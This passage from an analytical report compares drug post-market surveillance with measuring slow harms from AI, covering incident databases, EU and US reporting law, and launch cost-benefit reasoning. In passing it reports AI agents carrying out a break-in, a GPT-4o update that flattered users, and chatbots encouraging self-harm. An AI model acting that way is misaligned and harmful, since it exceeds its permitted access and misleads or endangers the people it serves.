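Surveillance often finds serious safety problems after a medicine is approved. Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 that of 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later received a serious safety warning or were withdrawn, typically about four years after approval. Most of these stayed on sale, so regulators usually judged that the benefits still outweighed the newly discovered harm.

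Companies do not always carry out the studies they are supposed to. Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, about a fifth had not started and about half were complete. A regulator that approves a drug expecting its risks to be studied later may therefore wait a long time for the results.

Searching large databases also produces false alarms. Suppose analysts test 1,000 combinations of drug and illness, of which ten are real harms, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm. They would find about eight of the ten. At the usual significance level, about 25 of the 990 harmless combinations would also appear harmful by chance, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

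A false alarm can do harm. In 2009 the FDA put its strongest warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal behaviour. A randomised trial of about 8,000 smokers later found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems, and the agency removed the warning in 2016. In the meantime, some smokers had probably avoided the drug and kept smoking.

Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain that it was not. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain was 80%. His complaint about the burden of proof is fair, although a statistically significant result does not mean a 95% chance that the harm is real, as the false alarms above show. Regulators can respond to weaker evidence with less drastic measures than withdrawal. In 2000, these could have been a trial of rofecoxib's effect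 on the heart and firm advice to try other painkillers first.

### The cost of slow approval

Demanding more evidence before approval would prevent some disasters, but patients can also die waiting for a good drug. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American caution was causing deaths, and estimated that the heart drug practolol, which was available in Britain, could save 10,000 Americans a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell was right that delay caused deaths, since other drugs of the same type do save lives, but his example had a serious harm that its trials had missed.

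The best evidence on the harm from delay comes from the 1990s, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This is a strong argument for speed, but the second figure leaves out undetected harms from drugs that stayed on sale. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, which suggests that some reviews were too hurried.

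Rofecoxib shows that delaying a drug can also cause harm. If VIGOR's figures held for everyone, keeping it from a million people for a year would have prevented about 6,000 heart attacks but led to about 8,000 more serious stomach events. Regulators could have improved on both outcomes by limiting the drug to people with healthy hearts and a high risk of ulcers.

Conditional approval makes the choice less stark. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate outcome, as long as the company then confirms the benefit. This got some life-saving drugs to patients with HIV sooner. But in 2011 the agency also used it to approve Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the confirming trial found no benefit, and Makena remained on the market until 2023.

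The condition therefore needs a deadline and a penalty, and the best time to start the trial is before approval. Once a drug is on sale, patients who want it have little reason to risk being given a placebo, just as many of METR's programmers would not work without AI. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants this kind of approval.

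## Watching for slow harms from AI: exposure, incident reports and the law

When researchers suspect that a drug is harmful, they can usually find out who took it, when and at what dose, because pharmacies and insurers keep records. No comparable records exist for AI, and it is less obvious what they should contain. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the study of air pollution between ambient exposure, which is the pollution in the air everyone shares, and personal exposure, which is the amount one person breathes in.

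Personal exposure to AI means choosing to use a system, for example to ask about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from algorithms that others have put in place, such as those that rank search results, score loan applications or sort patients in an emergency department. An AI system may assess the insurance claim of a man who has never opened a chatbot. Most studies would count him as a non-user, even though he is exposed.

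Personal exposure differs between individuals, so a cohort study can compare people with more and less of it. Ambient exposure may reach a whole country at once, so researchers must compare places or periods instead. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in the law or in a platform's safety filters as natural experiments. They concede that the two kinds of exposure overlap, since someone who scrolls through an AI-ranked feed chooses to open it but not what it shows.

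### Recording more than hours of use

Parikh and colleagues propose recording five things about each person's exposure. The table applies them to two invented sixteen-year-olds who each use a chatbot for half an hour a day, so both would give the same answer to a survey question about daily use.

| What to record | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A school laptop | Her own phone, at any hour |
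| Tools | A tutoring program | A companion app |
| Intensity | Steady, on school days | Every night, and rising |
| Purpose | Practising algebra | Comfort after arguments at home |
| Dependency | Uses a textbook when the program is down | Can't sleep until she has talked to it |

Researchers would also record the laws that apply, the company's safety filters and data rules, and properties of the model such as how often the company updates it.

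Exposure to AI already varies a great deal between social groups. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of university graduates. Graduates also tend to be healthier for other reasons, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would make AI look good for people's health. Companies' own data cover only users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. No nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health.

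### Harm to people who don't use AI

Most statistical methods assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. That is reasonable for a painkiller but often false for AI. When an AI system affects how one person behaves, it can also change what an algorithm shows her friends or how often they get replies from her.

Suppose half the students in a class start confiding in a chatbot. Their own use makes them two points lonelier on some scale, and everyone in the class becomes three points lonelier because friends reply less often. Users are then five points lonelier than before, and non-users three. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a difference of two points, although the class is four points lonelier on average. To find the full harm, she has to compare whole classes or schools.

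### A year-long study of teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in people aged 13 to 17. Researchers would recruit adolescents who had never been diagnosed with depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months. They would use phone logs as well as questionnaires, because people misjudge how much time they spend online. They would count a new case when a participant scored at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, or was diagnosed by a clinician.

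The entry rule should be stricter, because many depressed teenagers have no diagnosis. An undiagnosed boy who scored 14 on the first day and again a year later would count as a new case. Researchers should give everyone the questionnaire at the start and exclude those who score 11 or more.

The plan lists earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships as confounders. Friendships are especially hard to adjust for because they may be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. If a girl turns to a chatbot after a quarrel with her friends, researchers should adjust for the quarrel. But if she quarrelled with them because she had spent months talking to the chatbot, adjusting for the quarrel in the usual way would hide part of the harm.

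Parikh and colleagues recommend methods designed for this problem, including marginal structural models, which give some participants more weight than others. Suppose 80 of 100 participants who have just lost a friend become heavy users of a chatbot, compared with 20 of 100 who have not. Each participant's weight is one divided by the probability that someone with their history would use the chatbot as much as they did. Among those who lost a friend, each heavy user counts as 1.25 people (1 / 0.8) and each light user as five (1 / 0.2), so the 80 heavy users count as 100 people in total, and so do the 20 light users. The same calculation balances the participants who did not lose a friend. After weighting, heavy users are no more likely than light users to have just lost a friend.

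Researchers repeat this for each period of the study. They don't hold later friendships fixed, so the estimate includes any harm from losing friends because of the chatbot. The method corrects only for factors they measured.

If 10% of light users and 12% of heavy users became depressed during the year, a study would need about 3,900 people per group to detect the difference, according to Lehr's rule. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 15,000 per group. Unequal weights would increase both numbers somewhat. Even the larger study would involve fewer people than the trials in which users left Facebook and Instagram.

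### Why incident databases miss slow harms

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Volunteers send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to sort news stories for its own database. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined them for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the first held 1,460 incidents and the second held 9,218.

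A harm enters an incident database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and if the database then picks up the report and its definition of an incident covers the harm. Because the probabilities multiply, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each of these six steps has a 53% chance of being included. With a 50% chance at each step, its chance of being included is under 2%.

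Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal crash involving a driverless car, which is easily reported, with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. A gradual loss of skill would usually go unreported because the people affected would not notice it.

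Raw counts can mislead even when the harm is severe. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases where chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, they found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about broad patterns, including OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Matching entries in the OECD's database rose from eight to 77, but after removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers counted one harm in 2024 and four in 2025.

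They therefore estimated the denominator separately, by applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all the main chatbots, and then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were bad.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

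Mengesha and colleagues classify this harm as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but the harm per use is falling. After allowing for uncertainty, they give that classification a probability of 59%, with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for no clear classification.

This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. The researchers calculated the number of bad replies by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests, so the fall in the last row is just the fall in that failure rate. The tests also used especially difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. An independent estimate would require a sample of real conversations from several companies.

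The method shows how a harm can become more common while each use becomes safer. But Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be used to discover new ways AI causes harm, and that measuring harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report requires surveys and data from companies.

### What to divide a hospital's harms by

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for driverless cars, but no major regulator has set a method for turning the adverse events that hospitals count into a rate of harm from AI. Santoro suggests three possible denominators: the model's outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to its recommendations, and patient encounters in which the AI is active.

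Suppose a hospital uses software that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a year, it monitors 10,000 patients, calculates each patient's risk about 400 times and sends 5,000 warnings, all of which doctors answer. Staff find that its mistakes harmed 20 patients. The vendor then doubles how often the software calculates risk and how many warnings it sends, and the next year its mistakes again harm 20 of 10,000 patients.

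| Denominator | Harm in the first year | Harm in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 5 per million | 2.5 per million |
| Warnings answered by a doctor | 4 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Patients | 2 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |

By the first two measures, the software became twice as safe, although it harmed as many patients as before and interrupted doctors twice as often. The second measure's denominator also leaves out missed cases, which may be the software's worst mistakes, because doctors can't respond to a warning they never received. The number of patients is the best denominator here, even though it includes many for whom the software made no difference.

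None of the three would reveal a loss of skill like the one suspected in Poland, because it would appear in colonoscopies done without AI, which involve no model output, no AI recommendation and no encounter with active AI. A hospital would have to count those colonoscopies separately.

Santoro adds that even an accurate rate cannot show whether AI caused the harm. He also wants hospitals to report rates separately by race, gender, insurance and type of care, because an average can hide harm to one group.

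Most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes eight standard fields for recording these decisions, including the expert's question, the AI's recommendation and reasons, and whether the expert overruled it. A steady fall in overruled recommendations could be an early sign that doctors have stopped checking, but it could also mean that the software has improved. A hospital could tell which by regularly giving doctors test cases that contain known errors. Tempest-Walters has not yet tested whether the records would predict harm to patients.

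### What EU law requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers among its examples. According to Standard Intelligence's summary, Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse relevant data throughout the system's lifetime.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

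Both articles formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but few companies probably have to comply with them yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

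The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so companies may have a duty to monitor high-risk systems before the rules defining those systems apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both articles as applicable since August for AI in regulated products. However, the amended Act exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, this exemption covers every system now on sale.

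This exemption particularly hinders the search for slow harms. If a private employer buys hiring software in 2027 and the vendor never redesigns it, the software could stay outside Article 72 indefinitely, even though it would have the longest record of use to study. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how companies should analyse their data. The template could therefore include fields for a denominator, a comparison group and a list of suspected slow effects, although companies would not have to use it.

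General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. That duty has applied since August 2025, but it is unclear which incidents it covers, even among sudden ones. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

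### Whether a slow harm is a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes, including death and serious harm to health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts chronic disease as serious harm, along with psychological disease that interferes with daily life. Depression could therefore qualify, even if it developed slowly. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

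The word "incident" is a greater obstacle. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. If a boy stops seeing his friends because a chatbot is always available and agreeable, the chatbot may be working as intended. The flattery that followed the April 2025 GPT-4o update fits the definition better because OpenAI had not intended it.

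The draft also requires that the harm would not, or at least would probably not, have happened without the incident. A harm that only statistics can reveal may fail this test in every individual case. If heavy chatbot use raises the share of teenagers who become depressed from 10% to 12%, it accounts for two of every 12 cases among heavy users, so the chance that it caused any particular case is about 17%.

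In general, the chance that an exposure caused a given case is (R − 1) / R, where R is the number of times by which the exposure multiplies the risk. It passes 50% only when the risk more than doubles. In the APPROVe trial, rofecoxib multiplied the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 1.92, which gives 48%. Under a strict "more likely than not" rule, Merck would not have had to report any of those events based on that result. Article 73 mentions only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so regulators could accept less. They would do better to require a report whenever a sound study shows an increase in harm across a group, even if nobody can say which cases the system caused.

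Some diffuse harms do qualify. One of the draft's examples is a hiring system that excludes people because of their ethnicity, even though each applicant sees only her own rejection. The Commission wants breaches of fundamental rights reported only when the interference is significant and on a large scale, so a large number of victims makes a report more likely. A slight decline in a billion people's reasoning would probably not count, because it is not a disease and, in most cases, does not breach anyone's rights.

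For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, while the EU's medical device law covers harm to health. That law's definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect", which might cover a loss of skill among doctors better than the AI Act's definition does.

### Monitoring medical AI in the United States

Manufacturers in the United States generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This test is easier to meet than the one in the EU's draft, but someone still has to connect an injury with the device. A doctor who misses an adenoma while the software is off has no obvious reason to report the software.

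The FDA has begun to consider more active monitoring. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect a gradual decline when patients, equipment or clinical practice change. The request imposed no requirements, and it concerned the performance of devices, not the skill of the doctors who use them.

Santoro describes current federal rules on medical AI as disclosure rules, which have companies and hospitals explain things like training data and how they manage bias. The Department of Health and Human Services has proposed withdrawing some of these rules. California's law on frontier AI does require incident reports, as will New York's from 2027, but Mengesha and colleagues note that these laws cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

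### Where AI differs from a drug

A rofecoxib tablet sold in 2003 was the same as one sold in 2000, but a chatbot may change several times during a one-year study. Companies should therefore record the model's version and the date with every use. They could also release each update to a randomly chosen half of users a few months early, which would reveal effects that appear within that time. For slower effects, researchers could group versions by a lasting feature, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. The FDA already lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes to AI devices, and researchers could use the same paperwork as a history of versions.

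Few people will remain unexposed to AI for long. Parikh and colleagues report that 57% of US adults use generative AI for at least one personal purpose and that two-thirds of teenagers have used chatbots. Health surveys should start asking about AI now, while there is still a large group of non-users to follow. Companies could introduce a new feature one region at a time. Comparing regions would also reveal harm to non-users, which comparing users with their non-using neighbours would miss. Researchers could also compare countries before and after one of them changes its rules.

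People choose how much they use AI, so heavy users differ from light users in other ways too. A researcher can randomize part of that use by giving a free subscription to a random half of her volunteers. Suppose that half uses the chatbot for ten more minutes a day than the other half and ends the year 0.02 standard deviations lonelier. If the subscription affects loneliness only through chatbot use, that difference is the effect of the ten extra minutes a day. By Lehr's rule, the trial would need about 40,000 people per group to detect a difference that small, so a company would probably have to take part.

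AI companies also control the evidence. Insurers and hospitals keep records of medicine use, which drug manufacturers cannot withhold, but AI usage records generally stay with the developer. Parikh and colleagues call for compulsory data-sharing, independent audits and registries of exposure. A company could run approved researchers' programs on its own records and return only totals, as the organisations in the FDA's Sentinel System do. Auditors would have to check that the records were complete.

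EU law provides some access to the data needed to watch for slow harms. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but it covers a chatbot only if the EU designates the chatbot as one of these services. The July amendments to the AI Act also let the AI Office appoint outside experts to help with monitoring and order a company to keep data. These powers cover most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. However, the AI Office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass them to a university for a study of loneliness.

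Researchers with access to a company's logs still cannot study five years of use if the company deletes the logs after 30 days. Storing five years of intimate conversations would create a serious privacy risk, but most studies would not need the text. The company could delete each conversation on schedule and keep only the model version, the time spent and a broad category of purpose. For users who agree, it could link these records to a health survey.

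## Comparing a measured benefit with an uncertain harm

A company that has to decide this month can't use the results of a five-year study. It can still work out how large a suspected harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit, and how much it would be worth to learn the harm's actual size.

In an invented example, a company is about to release a writing assistant to ten million people. A trial has shown that it saves each user time worth $60 a year, or $600 million a year across all users. Some researchers suspect that regular use weakens people's ability to reason unaided, but nobody has measured this. The company expects to sell the assistant for five years. For simplicity, later years count as much as the first.

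### The harm that would cancel the benefit

The break-even harm is the size at which the loss equals the benefit, here $60 per user per year. Suppose economists estimate that scoring one standard deviation lower on a reasoning test reduces earnings by $2,000 a year. The break-even harm is then 0.03 standard deviations. Users wouldn't notice so small a loss, so a lack of complaints wouldn't show that there was no harm. By Lehr's rule, a trial would need about 17,800 people per group to detect a loss of this size.

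Under Circular A-4, a 2003 guide to cost-benefit analysis, US government agencies are supposed to do this kind of calculation when they can't put a figure on an important cost or benefit. The guide is back in force, but agencies often fail to comply with it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

The company also needs some idea of how likely each size of harm is. Suppose its advisers settle on these figures.

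| Possible harm | Chance | Yearly loss per user | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $0 | +$60 |
| Moderate (0.02 standard deviations) | 30% | $40 | +$20 |
| Large (0.10 standard deviations) | 20% | $200 | −$140 |

A manager who plans for the most likely case will assume no harm. But the average loss, weighted by these chances, is $52 per user, of which $40 comes from the large harm. The expected gain is therefore only $8 per user, or $80 million a year.

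The advisers' percentages are guesses, so the company should also ask what percentages would change its decision. If the chance of moderate harm stays at 30%, the launch stops being worthwhile once the chance of large harm passes 24%. The advisers' guess for large harm is 20%, so a small error could reverse the decision.

### What a holdout group is worth

Now suppose the company launches the assistant but keeps 100,000 randomly chosen people off it for a year, then tests their reasoning and that of 100,000 users. With groups this large, the margin of error is about 0.009 standard deviations, or $18 a year, which is easily small enough to detect the large harm.

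If the test reveals the large harm, the company withdraws the assistant and spares ten million people a net loss of $140 a year for four years, or $5.6 billion in total. There is a 20% chance of this, so the holdout is worth $1.12 billion on average. The holdout costs $14 million, which includes $6 million of saved time that the people in it give up and $8 million to test 200,000 people at $40 each.

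The holdout is worth nothing if its results couldn't change the company's decision to keep selling the assistant. The $1.12 billion also assumes that one year is long enough for a large harm to show up. If the chance of that is only 40%, the holdout is worth $448 million. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies choosing AI projects, likewise uses the value of perfect information only as an upper bound and takes into account what the specific experiment could reveal.

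### When it pays to wait

The company could instead run the trial with 100,000 volunteers and make everyone else wait a year. The table shows the expected total over five years, in millions of dollars, if the trial gives a clear answer. It leaves out the cost of testing and the small effects on the trial's participants.

| Plan | If withdrawal ends the harm | If the harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
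| Launch now, without a holdout | 400 | 400 |
| Launch now, with a holdout | 1,520 | 400 |
| Run a trial first and launch a year later | 1,440 | 1,440 |

If withdrawal ends the harm, launching with a holdout is slightly better, because users don't lose a year of benefits. If a year of use does permanent damage, the holdout's result comes too late to prevent it, and withdrawing the assistant would take away the $60 benefit and leave the $200 loss.

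Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the reasoning behind this for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Someone who preserves a valley this year can still build next year, but someone who builds can't restore the valley. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it in a form that, for this example, becomes:

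option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

B is the total net benefit of having the assistant in years two to five, and E denotes expected value. The first term, $1,440 million, is what the company can expect if it learns B before choosing. The second, $320 million, is what it can expect if it has to choose first. The difference, $1,120 million, equals the value of the holdout. Fisher explains that option value is the value of information to someone who has kept the freedom to act on it. Waiting costs the $80 million expected in the first year, so it is worth $1,040 million more than an irreversible launch.

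Delay is not always worth its cost. If the chance of large harm were 2% instead of 20%, and the chance of moderate harm stayed at 30%, a year's delay would cost $440 million and save at most $112 million. A holdout would still be worth far more than the $14 million it costs. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay achieves nothing if people can't learn more in the meantime, and that waiting can also do permanent damage, as it may with global warming.

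### Gans's case for launching sooner

The economist Joshua Gans argues that delay may teach us little about AI, because many of its harms appear only when people use it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he models a planner who chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which exceeds b. If the damage is real, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of people who use AI. The planner values the second period at δ times the first.

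If everyone uses AI straight away, the planner learns for certain whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. The expected value is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the first period's benefit and expected damage. The last is the second period's benefit, which people receive only if AI turns out to be safe. With b = $60, d = $200 and δ = 0.9, the total is positive as long as μ is below about 45%. Without learning, the limit would be 30% (60 / 200). A planner who thinks the chance of harm is 40%, and so expects to lose money in the first period, should still launch to learn whether AI is safe.

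The result changes if the launch is irreversible or if laboratory tests can find the harm before launch. The table shows the highest probability of harm at which everyone should still get the product immediately. The figures are calculated from Gans's payoff formulas because his draft misprints a sign in the formula for the 45% threshold.

| How people learn about the harm | Launch can be reversed | Launch can't be reversed |
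|---|---|---|
| They don't | 30% | 30% |
| Through use | 45% | 18% |
| In a laboratory that finds half of real harms | 30% | 23% |

When the chance of harm is above 18%, a planner who learns through use but can't reverse the launch should start with only some people. At 30%, the best share to start with is half.

Gans was replying to *Regulating Transformative Technologies* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), who assume that people learn about AI's harms over time, no matter how few people use it. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that AI is safe. They also assume that misuse of a more capable technology does more damage, and so find that faster improvement in the technology can justify slower adoption.

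### Whether more users means more knowledge

The disagreement depends on three probabilities, which the invented example can show together. Let t be the chance that a one-year trial would reveal the large harm if it exists, w the chance that a full launch with a holdout would, and r the chance that withdrawal would undo it. Waiting is the better choice when:

t − w × r > 0.07

The 0.07 is the $80 million cost of waiting divided by the $1,120 million at stake. If the trial is certain to reveal the harm and the harm is irreversible, the left side is 1 and the company should wait. If only general use could reveal the harm, as Gans supposes, t is zero and the company should launch.

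Gans is probably right that, for some harms, laboratory experiments can show the direct effects of AI but not how a whole society adjusts to it. If AI makes homework useless for assessing pupils, schools will change how they teach, and no one-hour experiment can show how that will turn out. A rare reaction such as psychosis may also go undetected until a million people have used the AI.

His assumption fits slow, diffuse harms less well. A skill that takes three years to fade will do so whether the product has 100,000 users or ten million. A few tens of thousands of people are enough to detect a loss of 0.03 standard deviations, and a full launch leaves fewer non-users to compare them with, so a trial is about as informative as a launch. If each has a 40% chance of revealing the harm within a year, waiting is better once the chance that the harm is permanent exceeds 18%.

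In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, Gans calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than the widest possible launch in every case. Companies may not run enough of these experiments on their own. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with AI's risks as well as society would want. Gans reads their work as showing that companies generally gain less than society does from learning about harms.

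In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology about which some facts emerge only as more people use it and others only as time passes. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on use that a regulator raises as evidence comes in. Their model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back, so the finding has little bearing on products that people can easily give up.

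### Habits, lost skills and going back

Software is easy to withdraw soon after release. OpenAI, for example, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. After five years of use, a company may not be able to withdraw a product at all, and withdrawing it doesn't necessarily undo its effects.

The evidence on lost skills is mixed. Experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after they stopped using their AI software, but a moderate loss is still possible. Adults can probably relearn most of a skill they once had, but a fifteen-year-old who has never written an essay without help would be learning to do so for the first time, and she may have left school by the time a study is finished. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of irreversibility, suggesting that it may be impossible to remove ChatGPT from them even if it clearly harms learning.

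Habits can also be hard to reverse when people's choices depend on what others do. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents made choices with real consequences about unrestricted AI tools for teenagers' schoolwork. They would pay more for the tools if more of the other teenagers used them, and this social pressure raised the amount by over 60%. A parent who regrets the decision may therefore keep paying so that their child doesn't fall behind.

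A company that calls its launch reversible should have to say which effects it could reverse. It might promise that users can export their work and return to the old tool, but it can't assure them that they will still be able to do the work themselves unless it has tested people who stopped using the product.

### Benefits that nobody counted

The $60 in the example covers only the time saved, and users may value the assistant for many other reasons. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For free chatbots, this surplus could be much larger than the revenue.

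Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues' *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) estimated the benefit to American users by asking roughly 1,900 of them whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have wanted $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. Companies earned only about $14 billion from consumers worldwide for such tools in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

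If each user of the hypothetical assistant valued it at the average of $124.50 a month, the yearly benefit would be $1,494 instead of $60, and the break-even harm would be a loss of 0.75 standard deviations in ability. That is a huge loss, so the company could launch without much worry. But the $124.50 average comes from asking people about losing every AI tool, and losing one of several competing assistants would matter far less to them.

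Users also vary widely around this average. Half would have accepted about $11 a month (roughly $137 a year) or less. If everyone suffered the large harm of $200 a year, users would still be well ahead on average, but more than half would be worse off.

The choices were hypothetical, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out effects such as digital addiction and the loss or gain of expertise. The estimate may also be too low, since 12% of people refused even $500. Respondents may already have allowed for harms they had noticed, in which case subtracting those harms would count them twice.

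A more serious problem is that people may value a product only because others have it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average if everyone else stayed on the app, according to the Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026). But current users were willing to pay $24 for the whole campus, including themselves, to lose access. The ordinary measure of consumer surplus thus showed a benefit even though students would have preferred that the product didn't exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up AI while others kept it, so their estimate could have the same flaw, especially for students and workers who fear falling behind. The flaw is less likely for someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a tap.

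### Skills and friendships in dollars

Many people will object to pricing a skill at $2,000 per standard deviation, because earnings are only part of the value of being able to think for oneself. A price based on earnings would put no value on a retired person's reasoning. Pricing a relationship is even harder to justify, because a student who loses touch with her sister isn't compensated when a stranger saves ten minutes. Adding up gains and losses across people lets a large gain for some cancel a serious loss for others.

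Not putting a money value on a harm can be worse in practice, because decision-makers may then ignore the harm. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on some health effects of its rules. Its analysis of a weaker rule then listed businesses' savings in dollars but gave no figures for the deaths and hospital stays that a stricter rule would have prevented. When officials were drafting the 2003 guide, the Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* criticized agencies for already ignoring benefits they couldn't price.

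Stating the break-even harm in the harm's own units avoids part of the problem. The company can then ask a panel of users whether they would accept a loss of 0.03 standard deviations in reasoning in exchange for the time they save, and does not have to put a price on reasoning. When a harm has the same unit as the benefit, subtracting it is enough, as when Google included future lost clicks in its launch score.

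Another approach sets a separate limit for each harm and doesn't let benefits offset the harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this for the risk that people lose control of AI. In one scenario, based on another group's judgements rather than measured data, a policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports both results without converting either into the other. The invented company could set a limit of 0.03 standard deviations for lost reasoning and another limit for lost time with friends, with stricter limits for children.

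Setting a limit on a harm still implies a price for it. If the company applied the same 0.03 limit to a product worth $600 a year to each user, it would be valuing a standard deviation of reasoning at $20,000 or more. Limits can also conflict with each other. Gan shows that a regulator who caps both the danger and the delay may be unable to meet both limits if safety research is too unproductive. A company has the same problem if it promises to rule out a five-year harm and to delay its launch by no more than one year.

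### Deciding in advance when to stop

By the time a holdout shows a bad result, the company has ten million customers and its managers have reasons to doubt the finding. It should therefore write a stopping rule before launch that states the outcome it will measure, the date, the result that would end the product and who will decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, applies the same standard of clarity to dangerous capabilities. It gave one policy 10% for its commitment to halt development, because the commitment was unclear and left too much to be decided at the time.

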